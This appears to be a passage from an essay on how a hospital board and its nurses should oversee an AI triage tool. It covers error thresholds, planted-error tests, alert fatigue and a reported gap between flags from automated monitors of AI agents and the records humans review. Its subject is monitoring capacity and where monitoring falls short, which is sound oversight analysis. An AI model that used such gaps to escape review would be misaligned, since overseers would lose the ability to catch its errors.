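| Missed emergencies, by type of patient, for the tool and for nurses alone | The tool misses fewer in that group, and the rate is below the threshold for checking | The rate is above the threshold, or the group is too small to tell |
| Share of planted errors that nurses catch, and of correct rankings they reject | None by itself | Nurses catch few errors, or reject many correct rankings |
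| Cases the tool declines to rank | It declines most of those it would get wrong | It ranks patients even when vital data are missing |
| Changes to the tool since the last review | None | The supplier has replaced the underlying model |

If nurses catch few of the tool's errors, they need a different kind of check rather than more of the same. They may need more time per patient, or to measure a vital sign again. If better checks don't help, the board should restrict the tool to patients it ranks accurately.

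The lawyer should also ask whether the triage tool runs on the same language model as her chatbot. If it does, someone should check any notes the tool writes for invented details.

She can then vote on each group of patients separately. The board might have nurses check every patient with chest pain or missing data, and one in twenty of the others. It could also set a date to look at the figures again.

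### Overcorrecting on purpose

Some boards may prefer their overseers to be too suspicious. If a missed heart attack is 200 times as bad as the burden of a check, checking is worthwhile whenever the tool misses a heart attack in more than one in 200 of the patients concerned. Even a sound tool with a 5% error rate would exceed that threshold tenfold. On these figures, the lawyer's alarm about the chatbot would push her towards the right vote for a bad reason, and the hospital would lose little if she remained too suspicious.

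Frequent checks can be justified even when people trust the AI tool. A nurse can believe it is right 95% of the time and still check every patient with chest pain, because a rare miss could do serious harm. Distrust would help only if she would otherwise skip the checks or do them carelessly.

Distrust can also lead her to reject correct rankings, which is much more harmful than checking them. Emergency patients wait in a queue, so moving someone up without good reason makes someone else wait longer. If she moved everyone up, the ranking would be useless. Green describes a similar harm in the courts, where judges overrode algorithms' recommendations in ways that increased detention.

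Checking everything can also backfire. Suppose the nurses in the earlier example try to check all 1,000 rankings and, because they are rushed, catch half of the 57 errors, or about 28. If they checked only the 100 patients with missing blood pressure, carefully enough to catch 95% of those 30 errors, they would catch about as many with a tenth of the checks. AI companies face the same limit on a larger scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agents' work a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. At that pace, they would need about two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 serious flags, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

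Alarm also fades, and a nurse may work with the triage tool for years. Operators in the spacecraft simulator kept checking after their trust had recovered, but only for one session. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on medical software which found that large numbers of alerts make clinicians accept fewer of them. If a hospital kept its nurses anxious with repeated warnings about AI, they could start to ignore the warnings. A standing rule to check every patient with chest pain would still apply after the nurses had stopped worrying, and the hospital could plant errors to test whether they were still doing the checks properly.
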